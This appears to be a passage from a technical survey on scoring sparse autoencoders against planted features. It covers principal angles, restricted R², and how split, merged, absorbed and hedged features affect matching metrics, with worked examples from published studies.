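Two subspaces have as many principal angles as the smaller one has dimensions, so two lines have one and two planes have two. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on.

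To compute the angles, choose perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace and make them the columns of two matrices, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. Every unit vector in the first subspace is $Q_1 a$ for some unit vector $a$, and every unit vector in the second is $Q_2 b$. Their cosine is $a^\top (Q_1^\top Q_2)\, b$, and its largest possible value is the largest singular value of $Q_1^\top Q_2$. The other singular values are the cosines of the other angles:

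$$Q_1^\top Q_2 = U\, \mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1, \dots, \cos\theta_k)\, V^\top$$

Here $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal matrices. Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*, developed accurate algorithms for finding these angles. Latents are rarely perpendicular, so the first step replaces them with perpendicular unit vectors that have the same span. The algorithms compute sines as well as cosines, which helps because the cosine of a very small angle is numerically indistinguishable from 1.

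Rotating the axes within either subspace replaces $Q_1$ by $Q_1 R$ and $Q_2$ by $Q_2 S$, where $R$ and $S$ are orthogonal. The product becomes

$$(Q_1 R)^\top (Q_2 S) = (R^\top U)\, \mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1, \dots, \cos\theta_k)\, (S^\top V)^\top$$

Since $R^\top U$ and $S^\top V$ are also orthogonal, the singular values do not change. For C, with stored axes $e_3, e_4$ and learned axes $u, v$, the matrix $Q_1^\top Q_2$ is a rotation by 45 degrees. Both its singular values are 1, so both principal angles are zero.

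The same calculation works for activations. If the columns are centred lists of values, one per sample, the cosines are called canonical correlations. A researcher can use them to compare C's learned activations with its stored coefficients, and the comparison doesn't depend on the axes.

### A plane tilted by 30 degrees

Suppose an SAE finds C's plane slightly wrong, tilted by 30 degrees about the axis $e_3$. It then contains $e_3$ and $w = \cos 30°\, e_4 + \sin 30°\, e_1$, so

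$$Q_1^\top Q_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.866 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the principal angles are 0 and 30 degrees. If the SAE describes this plane with axes turned by 45 degrees, the best cosines for $e_3$ and $e_4$ drop to 0.71 and 0.61, but the principal angles are still 0 and 30 degrees.

A researcher usually wants one number per feature. Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, list eight common distances and explain why all of them depend only on the principal angles. Any distance between subspaces of equal dimension that stays the same when the whole space rotates must have this property. One of them, the chordal distance, uses the projectors $P_1 = Q_1 Q_1^\top$ and $P_2 = Q_2 Q_2^\top$, the matrices that project any vector onto each subspace:

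$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\lVert P_1 - P_2 \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_i \sin^2\theta_i}$$

For the tilted plane, this is 0.5. A related measure, the overlap, is the average of the squared cosines, here $(1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875$. C's circle is evenly spread over its plane, so the overlap is the fraction of its variance kept when it is projected onto the tilted plane.

Because the overlap is an average, it can be high even when the learned subspace misses a dimension. If a learned subspace contains 15 of a feature's 16 dimensions and is perpendicular to the last, the overlap is 0.94, but the largest principal angle is 90 degrees. The overlap is also worth comparing with chance. A random $l$-dimensional subspace of an $n$-dimensional space has an average overlap of $l/n$ with any fixed subspace, which is 0.5 for a plane in four dimensions and 0.016 for a plane in 128 dimensions.

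### Subspaces of different dimensions

The number of latents assigned to a feature often differs from the feature's dimension. Ye and Lim show that the distances extend to this case. The distance from the smaller subspace to the nearest subspace of the same dimension inside the larger one equals the distance from the larger subspace to the nearest subspace of its dimension that contains the smaller one. The formula above still gives this value for the chordal distance.

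This distance is zero whenever one subspace contains the other. If an SAE learns only the line along $e_3$, its distance from C's plane is zero, although half of C is missing. If it learns the three-dimensional space of $e_1, e_3, e_4$, the distance is again zero, although A has become part of the feature. Ye and Lim also give a stricter version that counts every missing dimension as an angle of 90 degrees. For a $k$-dimensional and an $l$-dimensional subspace, the chordal distance becomes

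$$\sqrt{\lvert k - l \rvert + \sum_i \sin^2\theta_i}$$

Both the line and the three-dimensional space are then at distance 1 from C's plane.

### Comparing the span of the whole dictionary

Principal angles computed once, between the span of all latents and the span of all planted directions, don't distinguish the line-mixed dictionary from the plane-rotated one. Both span all four dimensions, so both get a perfect score. The merged dictionary spans only three dimensions, but these lie inside the four-dimensional space, so it also gets a perfect score unless the researcher counts the missing dimension.

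Overcomplete dictionaries make the problem worse. In 100 dimensions, 3,200 random latents almost certainly span the whole space, so their span contains the span of any planted features.

The angles are informative only if the researcher computes them separately for each planted feature. The table gives the cosine of the largest principal angle, using the best single latent for each of A and B and the best two latents for C.

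| Learned dictionary | Admissible? | Whole span | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted and rescaled | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plane-rotated | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Line-mixed | No | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Split | Depends on the assumptions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Merged | No | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |

The plane-rotated and line-mixed dictionaries get different results when scored with principal angles. But a principal angle ignores sign, as the absolute cosine does, so the ordinary cosine is still the better choice for A and B.

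Computing angles for each feature requires assigning it a group of latents, and the size of that group needs a limit. Adding a latent can only shrink the angles or leave them unchanged, so a group that includes every latent matches every feature. For example, the earlier SAE has latents along $\pm h_1, \dots, \pm h_4$, each mixing all four axes equally. Together they span a space that contains C's plane, but any two that span a plane have an overlap with C of exactly 0.5, the same as a random plane does on average.

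Subspace clustering, an older field, avoids this decision by grouping samples instead of latents. It assumes that each sample comes from a single subspace, but Bhalla and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when features add up. A sample may then contain A, B and C at once, so the researcher has to group the latents.

### Why a plane needs at least three latents

A basic SAE can't cover C with two latents. Its activations are never negative, so two latents can reach only the wedge between their directions. Likewise, $k$ latents can't cover a $k$-dimensional subspace. If their directions $w_1, \dots, w_k$ are linearly independent, the only way to write $-w_1$ as a combination of them is to give $w_1$ the coefficient $-1$, which the SAE can't do. If the directions are dependent, they don't span the subspace. Covering every direction therefore takes at least $k+1$ latents.

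*On the Cardinality of Positively Linearly Independent Sets* (2015) credits this lower bound to a 1954 paper by Davis and adds an upper bound of $2k$ for sets in which no vector is superfluous. According to *Exact Risk Ratios for Weighted Data Selection in Linear Regression* (2026), such a set with exactly $2k$ vectors must consist of $k$ opposite pairs. For C, three latents 120 degrees apart are enough, and so are four along $\pm e_3$ and $\pm e_4$. In both cases, no point on the circle needs more than two active latents.

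The SAE can avoid the bound if C is active on every sample. It can use its decoder bias to shift the circle until both coordinates are positive, and then two latents suffice. But if C is often off, both latents would have to fire when C is absent.

Matching latents to the two stored axes is therefore the wrong test, even for an ideal SAE. With three latents 120 degrees apart, the best cosines for $e_3$ and $e_4$ average between 0.68 and 0.97, depending on how the three are rotated. With four latents, the directions can match the stored axes exactly, but two latents are left over. The activations still don't match, because the latent along $e_3$ is inactive for half the circle, so its correlation with the stored coefficient is only 0.92 on samples that contain C.

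### Errors that a subspace score forgives

Principal angles don't change when directions rotate within a subspace, so they are a suitable score only if the generator allows every such rotation. Suppose a researcher treats A and B as one two-dimensional feature. The mixed directions $p$ and $q$ span the same plane as $e_1$ and $e_2$, so both angles are zero and the score doesn't show the error. The test for reducible features by Engels and colleagues guards against this because it counts A and B as two features.

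The span also doesn't determine the shape of a feature inside it. Suppose a generator plants seven evenly spaced points on a circle, like the weekdays that Gupta and colleagues found in Llama. A dictionary with seven latents, each pointing halfway between two neighbouring days, spans the correct plane, so the principal angles are zero even though every latent is about 26 degrees from the nearest day.

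The angles also don't show whether the SAE can reconstruct the feature. Two latents along $e_3$ and $e_4$ span C's plane, but with non-negative activations they reproduce only a quarter of the circle exactly and explain half of its variance overall. A score has to use activations as well as directions to detect this failure.

### Restricted R² on planted shapes

Bhalla and colleagues propose such a score. They say that an SAE captures a $k$-dimensional feature if a fixed group of at most $k$ latents, with the activations that the SAE gives them, reconstructs every point of the feature within a chosen tolerance. To measure how close an SAE comes to this, they compute a restricted R²:

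1. Run the SAE on mixed samples and keep those in which the feature is active.
2. Choose $n$ latents one at a time, each time taking the decoder direction that explains most of the remaining variance in the feature's true contribution.
3. Set all other activations to zero and decode.
4. Compute the share of the true contribution's variance that this partial reconstruction explains.

A value near 1 with $n = k$ indicates capture. They also try group sizes from two below $k$ to two above it.

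A basic SAE's activations are non-negative, so it can't capture C with two latents, and the score for this feature can't reach 1 at $n = 2$. If three latents 120 degrees apart cover the circle, keeping two of them gives a restricted R² of 0.46, and keeping all three gives 1.

With opposite pairs, the score may never reach 1. The selection in step 2 allows negative multiples of a direction, so once it has chosen $e_3$ and $e_4$, no variance remains and it no longer favours $-e_3$ and $-e_4$ over unrelated latents. Without them the score stays at 0.5, although the full SAE reconstructs C perfectly. Selecting latents by how much they improve the actual reconstruction would avoid this error.

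Bhalla and colleagues also prove that low reconstruction error leads to capture if $k$ latents span the feature and every pair of latents in the dictionary has an absolute cosine below $1/(2k-1)$. The proof uses an idealised encoder whose coefficients may be negative. For a plane, this limit is 1/3. But any three directions in a plane include two with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, so the theorem doesn't apply to an SAE that covers a circle with non-negative activations.

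Bhalla and colleagues' synthetic data contains 48 planted shapes in 128 dimensions: six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. Each shape lies in its own random subspace of one to four dimensions, and all have the same average size so that large shapes don't dominate training. Each sample is the sum of random points from four shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million samples, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents per sample.

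They describe three outcomes:

- **Shattering.** Different latents respond to different parts of the shape, and few of them fire together. Moving along the shape passes activity from one latent to the next.
- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of latents represents the whole shape.
- **Dilution.** Many overlapping latents fire at each point, and no small group accounts for the shape.

As the number of active latents allowed per sample increased, the SAEs moved from shattering through capture to dilution. Restricted R² peaked at about four active latents per sample. This is surprisingly low, because the four shapes in a sample together have about ten dimensions on average. Four latents can't fully reconstruct all of them, so the peak marks the best of the settings tested but doesn't by itself establish capture.

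In a second analysis, Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates whether each pair of latents tends to fire together or exclude each other, given the activity of all other latents. Latents for the same shape formed the clearest groups at about 8 to 16 active latents, a higher number than in the first analysis. Bhalla and colleagues expect latents to fire together under capture, to exclude each other under shattering, and to show a mixture of both under dilution. For C, though, even the ideal four-latent solution would give a mixture, because the latents along $e_3$ and $-e_3$ never fire together.

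On Llama-3.1-8B, they had labelled examples of concepts such as years, colours and temperatures, but no planted subspaces. The score kept rising well past each concept's estimated dimension before levelling off. They conclude that current SAEs dilute these concepts, but some of the excess may come from the extra latents that non-negative activations require.

### How many latents a larger subspace needs

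A limit on active latents can force an SAE to split a subspace into many pieces. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a lower bound on their number. Suppose a $k$-dimensional feature has strength $t$, and the SAE may use only $s$ latents for it at a time, with $s < k$. To reconstruct every value of the feature within an error of $\varepsilon$, the number of latents $N$ must satisfy

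$$N \ge C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(k-s)/s}$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$.

The proof compares areas on the sphere of radius $t$ that contains the feature's values. Any $s$ latents span a subspace of at most $s$ dimensions, and the points within $\varepsilon$ of it form a band whose share of the sphere is at most proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{k-s}$. There are at most $sN^s$ ways to choose the active latents. The bands from all these choices must together cover the feature's values, so $N^s$ has to grow at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{k-s}$.

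If only one latent is active at a time, reconstructing a circle of radius 1 to within an error of 0.1 takes exactly 32 latents, because each covers 5.7 degrees on either side of its direction. Halving the allowed error to 0.05 raises the number to 63. With two active latents, three latents in total are enough for perfect reconstruction. For a 16-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32,768 with one active latent, but only doubles it with eight.

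The theorem assumes that the feature's values fill at least a small patch of the sphere. It doesn't apply to the days of the week, which are seven isolated points that seven latents can reconstruct perfectly, one for each day.

Even when enough latents are allowed to be active, a penalty on the sum of activations favours adding extra ones. At 45 degrees on C's circle, latents along $e_3$ and $e_4$ need activations of 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total, while a latent along the diagonal needs only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding a latent along any such in-between direction lowers the penalised loss, provided the penalty is not too large. The result doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

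As an alternative, they propose SASA, an autoencoder that switches whole groups of latents on and off. Coefficients within an active group can be positive or negative, so a group needs only $k$ latents to cover $k$ dimensions.

They compared SASA with TopK on 256 planted features of 1 to 16 dimensions in a 768-dimensional space, with four features in each sample. Both methods had 4,096 decoder directions. For TopK, they projected each latent's contribution onto a feature's subspace and counted the latents that made up 90% of the total squared length. For SASA, they counted the groups whose combined span contained 90% of the feature's subspace.

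| Units counted per feature | Active latents per sample | 1 dim. | 4 dim. | 8 dim. | 12 dim. | 16 dim. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK latents | 64 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| TopK latents | 32 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |
| SASA groups of 16 | 64 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| SASA groups of 8 | 32 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

In all but one case, TopK used about two latents per dimension. This is the number expected if each dimension is represented by a pair of latents pointing in opposite directions, so the counts probably result from non-negative activations rather than harmful fragmentation.

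The exception, 646.8 latents for a 16-dimensional feature, appeared when only 32 latents could be active. If the planted dimensions are spread evenly from 1 to 16, four features have 34 dimensions on average, so the limit is too tight for many samples. The SAE seems to have reconstructed the largest features less well as a result. The variance it explained within their subspaces fell from 92.6% to 47.1%, while the figure for 12-dimensional features barely changed. Some latents must also be counted for more than one feature, because seven features with 646.8 separate latents each would need more than the 4,096 available. The jump therefore reflects poor reconstruction and sharing between features as well as splitting.

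The SASA counts are more lenient, because they check only whether the groups contain the feature. A group of 16 latents gets full credit for a one-dimensional feature even if it also spans 15 other dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi measured this excess in another test, with groups of ten latents and features of one to eight dimensions. Groups matched to one-dimensional features used an average of 7.1 dimensions, and a penalty on unneeded dimensions lowered this to 4.2. For eight-dimensional features, the penalty lowered the average only from 8.1 to 7.9. Under Ye and Lim's stricter distance, a seven-dimensional group is 2.4 away from a one-dimensional feature even if it contains that feature exactly.

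## How should split and merged features be scored?

One planted feature may end up spread over several latents even if it has only a single direction, and one latent may cover several features. A score has to distinguish four cases:

- Copies: two latents have the same direction and fire on the same samples, and each carries part of the coefficient.
- Divided firings: two latents have the same direction but take turns, so each responds to only some of the samples that contain the feature.
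- Merging: one latent points between two features and responds to both.
- Absorption: a child feature fires only when its parent does. The child's latent also carries the parent's direction, and the parent's own latent stays silent on those samples.

The table shows direction-based and activation-based scores for each case. All features have strength 1. In the first three cases, each feature fires independently on 10% of samples. In the last case, the parent fires on 25% of samples and the child on 5%. The final column gives the correlation after a linear fit to all the latents involved.

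| Case | Best cosine | Best activation correlation | Correlation with all latents combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divided firings | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Merging | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Absorption, parent | 1 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Absorption, child | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

An activation correlation of about 0.7 can come from a harmless split or from a merge. Cosine similarity distinguishes the two, but it is 0.71 for both an absorbing latent and a merged one.

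### A feature that two latents share

The 0.69 comes from a short calculation. Suppose A fires with probability $p$, and a coin toss decides which of two latents responds. Each latent fires with probability $p/2$, so its covariance with A's coefficient is $p(1-p)/2$. The variances are $p(1-p)$ for the coefficient and $\tfrac{p}{2}(1-\tfrac{p}{2})$ for the latent, which gives

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{2-p}}$$

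For $p = 0.1$ the correlation is 0.69. With ten latents instead of two, the 2 in the formula becomes 10 and the correlation drops to 0.30. However many latents there are, they still sum exactly to the coefficient.

The two latents have cosine 1 but never fire together. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that both this case and its opposite, perpendicular latents that always fire together, can occur even if both SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly.

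A real encoder is deterministic, so when it splits a feature between latents, the split must depend on something in the data. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B with two latents for words that start with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase. They don't consider this split a problem, since both latents are easy to find and either level of detail may be useful.

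Limits on active latents and penalties on total activation don't discourage dividing a feature between latents that fire on different samples, because both apply to one sample at a time. *C²R* (2026) therefore proposes a penalty that sums the Euclidean norm of each latent's activations over a batch. If feature A fires $n$ times at strength 1, the penalty is $\sqrt{n}$ for a single latent and $2\sqrt{n/2}$, or 41% more, for two latents that split those samples evenly. It is still $\sqrt{n}$ for two exact copies that each fire at half strength on every sample, so this penalty alone doesn't remove them.

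### Is absorption an error?

If we drop C from the running example, let B fire only when A does, and fix both strengths at 1, the only possible samples are $0$, $e_1$ and $e_1 + e_2$. The planted basis uses two active latents for $e_1 + e_2$. A dictionary with the directions $e_1$ and $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ uses only one, with an activation of $\sqrt2$, and still reconstructs every sample exactly. If A fires on 25% of samples and B on 5%, this dictionary reduces the average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25 and the average total activation from 0.30 to 0.27.

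Chanin and colleagues prove that training pushes gradually towards this solution. They let the child's latent carry a fraction $\delta$ of the parent's direction, while the parent's encoder subtracts the same fraction of the child's direction. Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1, and on samples with both features the activations add up to $2 - \delta$. Their proof doesn't fix the decoder direction at length 1. With that constraint, the total is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises.

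Whether the absorbed dictionary is correct depends on what the generator assumes:

- If the only requirement is that coefficients are sparse and non-negative, the dictionary is admissible. It produces the same data as the planted basis, so a cosine score of 0.854 would be a false negative. If the assumptions also ask for as few active features as possible, the planted basis is the one that fails.
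- If the generator states that one feature fires only alongside the other, the dictionary is wrong, because its two latents never fire together.

The data can also rule out the absorbed dictionary. If strengths vary, a sample $a\,e_1 + b\,e_2$ with $b > a$ would need a negative coefficient on $e_1$ in that dictionary. Tilting the second latent further towards $e_2$ fixes this only if $b/a$ has an upper limit. If the child sometimes fires without its parent, no version of the absorbed dictionary works.

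SAEs still absorb features, though less completely, when the parent feature's strength varies or the child sometimes fires without it. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four features perfectly when they fired independently, but learned the absorbed solution when one feature (the child) fired only alongside another (the parent). When they let the parent's strength vary, the parent's latent had an activation of only 0.22 on a sample with both features at strength 1, and it switched off completely when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. In another test, where 5% of the child's firings happened without the parent, the parent's latent reached 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. These are errors under either set of assumptions, because the non-negative data no longer allow full absorption.

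Absorption can also make a score depend on how a tie is broken. The F1 score in the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pairs each latent with the planted feature closest in direction, but the latent $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ is equally close to the parent and the child. Its F1 is 1 if it is paired with the child, but only 0.33 if it is paired with the parent, because it detects only a fifth of the parent's firings.

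### Best matches and capacities

The simplest many-to-one score is MMCS averaged over latents. It gives full credit to both halves of a split feature, but also to a dictionary that consists of a thousand copies of $e_1$.

Averaging over planted features instead favours large dictionaries. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023), which compares neurons across networks, gives an example with two sets of three unrelated units and a third set that contains all six. Each small set matches the large one perfectly, although the small sets have nothing in common. The match stays perfect even if every unit in the small set must have a different partner.

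A compromise is to match each planted feature to at most $r$ latents and each latent to only one feature. A researcher can compute this with the Hungarian algorithm by listing every planted feature $r$ times. With $r = 2$, the split dictionary from the running example forms five perfect pairs. But this also leaves duplicates unpenalized, up to $r$ latents per feature. The earlier SAE in which half of the 4,096 latents were copies has an MCC of about 0.58, and with $r = 2$ it would score 1. The choice of $r$ should therefore follow from the generator's assumptions, with $r = 1$ if they allow no splitting.

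### Soft matching

Khosla and Williams avoid a fixed limit by letting matches be fractional. Think of each planted feature as a warehouse that ships goods to the latents. With $N$ features and $L$ latents, every feature ships $1/N$ of the total and every latent receives $1/L$. If $P_{ij}$ is the amount that goes from feature $i$ to latent $j$, the score is

$$\max_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \cos(d_i, w_j), \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac1N, \qquad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac1L$$

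Split and merged features can be scored by solving an optimal transport problem between features and latents. Khosla and Williams use correlations between activations, but cosines work too. When there are equally many features and latents, at least one optimal plan is a one-to-one pairing, so the score equals the average similarity of the matched pairs. In Khosla and Williams's example with three sets, each small set scores 50% against the large one.

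Soft matching penalizes splitting only when some features are split into more latents than others. In the split dictionary, each of the four features supplies a weight of 0.25 and each of the five latents must receive 0.2. The two copies of $e_1$ must receive 0.4 in total, so 0.15 has to come from features at cosine 0, and the score is 0.85. If all four features had two latents each, the weights would balance and the score would be 1. The same is true for ten copies of each feature, or any other equal number.

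Suvorikova and colleagues replace the equal amounts with each latent's share of the energy (its average squared activation). They compare pairs of trained SAEs, but the planted basis and its coefficients can replace one of them. If two latents split a feature by firing on different inputs, their energies add up to the feature's, so the amounts balance and the cosine score is 1. With activation similarities, each half still matches the whole at only 0.71. Two copies that each carry half of the coefficient don't balance, because each has only a quarter of the feature's energy.

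Their plan can also measure absorption. In the example with a 25% parent and a 5% child, the planted energies are 0.25 and 0.05, and the learned energies are 0.20 for $e_1$ and 0.10 for the absorbing latent. The best plan based on activation similarities sends 20% of the parent's energy to the absorbing latent, which is exactly the share of the parent's firings that this latent took over. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this for two features and two latents. In a full dictionary, other latents compete for the same energy and can distort the figure.

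Energy weighting also has a loophole, because rare features barely affect the score. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, the most common feature would weigh as much as 800 of the rarest if all were equally strong, so an SAE could miss those 800 and its score would drop only slightly.

### Regression on a group of latents

The most direct way to credit a split feature is to predict its coefficient from a group of latents and report R². For the 10% example, the prediction is the sum of the two activations, and R² is 1. Chanin and colleagues choose the group by adding latents to a probe one at a time and stopping when the next one raises F1 by less than 0.03. In their examples of real splits, the second latent raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

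The line-mixed dictionary passes under this score, as it does under the R² computed from all latents. The span of $p$ and $q$ contains both $e_1$ and $e_2$, so a group with these two latents predicts either coefficient perfectly, even though neither feature has its own latent.

Two restrictions prevent this. The first caps the rank of each group, so the latents for a feature may not span more dimensions than the feature has. The second makes the groups disjoint, so no latent can count for two features. The table gives the average R² for A and B, with equal variances except in the absorption case, which again uses rates of 25% and 5%.

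| Learned dictionary | Any group of latents | Rank 1 and disjoint groups |
|---|---|---|
| Divided firings | 1 | 1 |
| Line-mixed | 1 | 0.5 |
| Merged | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Absorbed | 1 | 0.875 |

Both restrictions are necessary. With disjoint groups but no cap on rank, both $p$ and $q$ could be assigned to A, giving it a perfect score and leaving nothing for B. With a cap but overlapping groups, the merged latent would count for both features, and the score would be 0.5 instead of 0.25.

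The cap limits rank, not the number of latents, so C can have the three or more latents needed for a plane. It also allows for the splits in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), where two groups of latents each capture part of a curved shape and add up to the whole shape. In practice, latents are never exactly parallel, so the researcher has to choose how large an angle between them to ignore.

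The restrictions count absorption as an error because the parent's group can't include the absorbing latent. This is appropriate only if the generator's assumptions or the data rule out absorption. If absorption is admissible, the unrestricted score treats it correctly but still passes the line-mixed dictionary.

### When SAEs learn combinations

A latent may also represent a combination of features, such as "blue square", when each feature also occurs in other combinations. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this with two sets of two features. Every sample contained one feature from each set, and all four pairs were equally likely. A small network compressed the data into two dimensions, where it placed the two features of each set in opposite directions. The researchers then trained SAEs on the compressed data.

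When the two features in a sample had equal strength, only one of the five SAEs in the main setting found any planted features. The other four learned pairs of features. Varying the learning rate and the sparsity penalty by a factor of 100 produced only one mostly correct SAE. Anders and colleagues concede that the pairs may be the more natural description of such data, because each sample then needs only one latent.

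They were more surprised that SAEs learned pairs even more consistently when the two strengths varied independently. The penalty on total activation may explain this. A sample with strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$ has a total activation of $\alpha + \beta$ in the planted basis. In the basis of pairs, which is the planted basis rotated by 45 degrees, the total is $\sqrt2$ times the larger strength. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average total is 1 in the planted basis and 0.94 in the basis of pairs. The penalty is therefore lower on average for the pairs, although both descriptions use two active latents. The pairs are an error here because their coefficients aren't independent.

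In a final test, 75% of samples contained only one feature. More SAEs found the planted features, but some still learned pairs. By the same calculation, the planted basis now has the lower average total (0.63 against 0.77), so the remaining pairs are probably failures of training.

### Absorption and hedging in trained SAEs

Absorption in a language model can be very hard to detect from cosine similarity. In one SAE that Chanin and colleagues examined, a latent detects words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on the word "short". Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its cosine with the direction for "starts with S" is 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed this small component, deleting the latent no longer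 had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) found absorption in every SAE it tested on language models, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Its measure needs a human label, such as "starts with S", to define the parent feature. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) questions whether the absorbing latents are really children of such a parent. One of them fires on 4,379 tokens, and only 56% of those start with S. The strict hierarchies in synthetic data are therefore a simplification, but they make it certain which feature is the parent.

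Narrow SAEs have a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging. When a feature has no latent, the SAE reduces its error by representing part of that feature in a latent for another one. In *Feature Hedging*, they trained an SAE with one latent on two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$. $f_1$ fired on 25% of samples, and $f_2$ fired on a fifth of those and never without $f_1$. The latent learned $f_1$ with about a quarter as much $f_2$ mixed in.

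A simple calculation predicts the direction of the mixing. For a latent that fires at constant strength exactly when $f_1$ does, the best contribution is the average sample with $f_1$ minus the average sample without it:

$$f_1 + \big[P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)\big]\, f_2$$

In the hierarchy, the bracket is 0.2, close to the measured value of a quarter. For independent features it is zero, and the trained latent learned $f_1$ alone. When $f_2$ fired on 10% of samples with $f_1$ and 20% of those without it, the bracket is −0.1, and the trained latent contained a negative amount of $f_2$.

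A latent with a quarter of $f_2$ mixed in still has a cosine of 0.97 with $f_1$, so it passes even a strict threshold. To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. Hedging was greatest in narrow SAEs but was present at every width tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents. Absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider, so changing the width reduces one error but increases the other. Matryoshka SAEs face the same trade-off, because their small inner dictionaries reduce absorption but increase hedging. In an example with one parent and three children, giving the inner dictionary's loss a weight of 0.25 made the two errors roughly cancel.

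Too tight a limit on active latents also causes mixing, even if the SAE has enough latents. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted 50 correlated features, with an average of 11 active per sample, and trained an SAE limited to five active latents. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same limit, so better reconstruction is not evidence that a merged solution is right.

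With a strong enough penalty, it can be cheaper to drop the children altogether. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyses a loss that charges $\lambda$ for every active latent. If $k$ children are active and ignoring what is specific to each adds an error of $\alpha^2$, coding only the parent saves $k-1$ latents and costs $k\alpha^2$. It is therefore cheaper when $\lambda$ exceeds

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

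Zhang calls this absorption too, but here the parent replaces its children, so in the terms used above it is merging.

Some failures are neither splits nor merges. Plascencia's SAEs recovered very few planted features, but explicit tests found splitting in only five of 200 runs, all with 512 latents, and no merged pairs. A score that counts only splits and merges would miss such failures.

### Is there one correct level of detail?

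Researchers disagree about whether SAEs of different sizes converge on one set of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that they don't in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They compared eight SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Latents whose highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve its reconstruction, because they captured information it had missed. Latents above 0.7 mostly repeated what the smaller SAE already had, and some were similar to several of its latents, which suggests that they were combinations of those latents.

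They then trained a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The second SAE used about four latents for each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts such as science, famous people and German. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a good deal of what the large SAE learned was not a combination of them.

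Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue for a single correct set of features. They assume that each input uses at most $K$ features and that the data contain every combination of $K$ features in sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that, under these assumptions, no dictionary of any size can describe every input exactly with fewer than $K$ active directions. A dictionary with fewer directions than the true one needs at least $2K$ active directions on some input. Colours and shapes don't meet the second assumption if every sample has exactly one of each. If their strengths are also fixed, one could add any vector to all the colour directions and subtract it from all the shape directions without changing the data.

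Their theory predicts that a parent lost to splitting should return once the SAE is large enough to represent both parent and children. They tested this on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE. In hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, recovery at each level was best at one of the two largest sizes. Some parents disappeared and then returned in larger SAEs, as predicted.

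The two sets of results are compatible, because most features can persist while others split or combine. The choice of sparsity may explain part of the difference. Leask and colleagues used a penalty on total activation, which can favour combinations, while Peng and colleagues stress that their prediction holds only if the number of active latents is right. In planted data, a parent feature missing at one width may therefore be present at the next, so testing at only one width can make a temporary effect of width look like a permanent failure.

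## How is a metric built for a stated equivalence class?

A score can treat the plane-rotated and line-mixed dictionaries differently only if it takes account of which changes the generator allows. There are four ways to turn a list of admissible changes into a number:

- Search the admissible versions of the planted basis for the one closest to the learned dictionary.
- Compare only quantities that no admissible change can alter.
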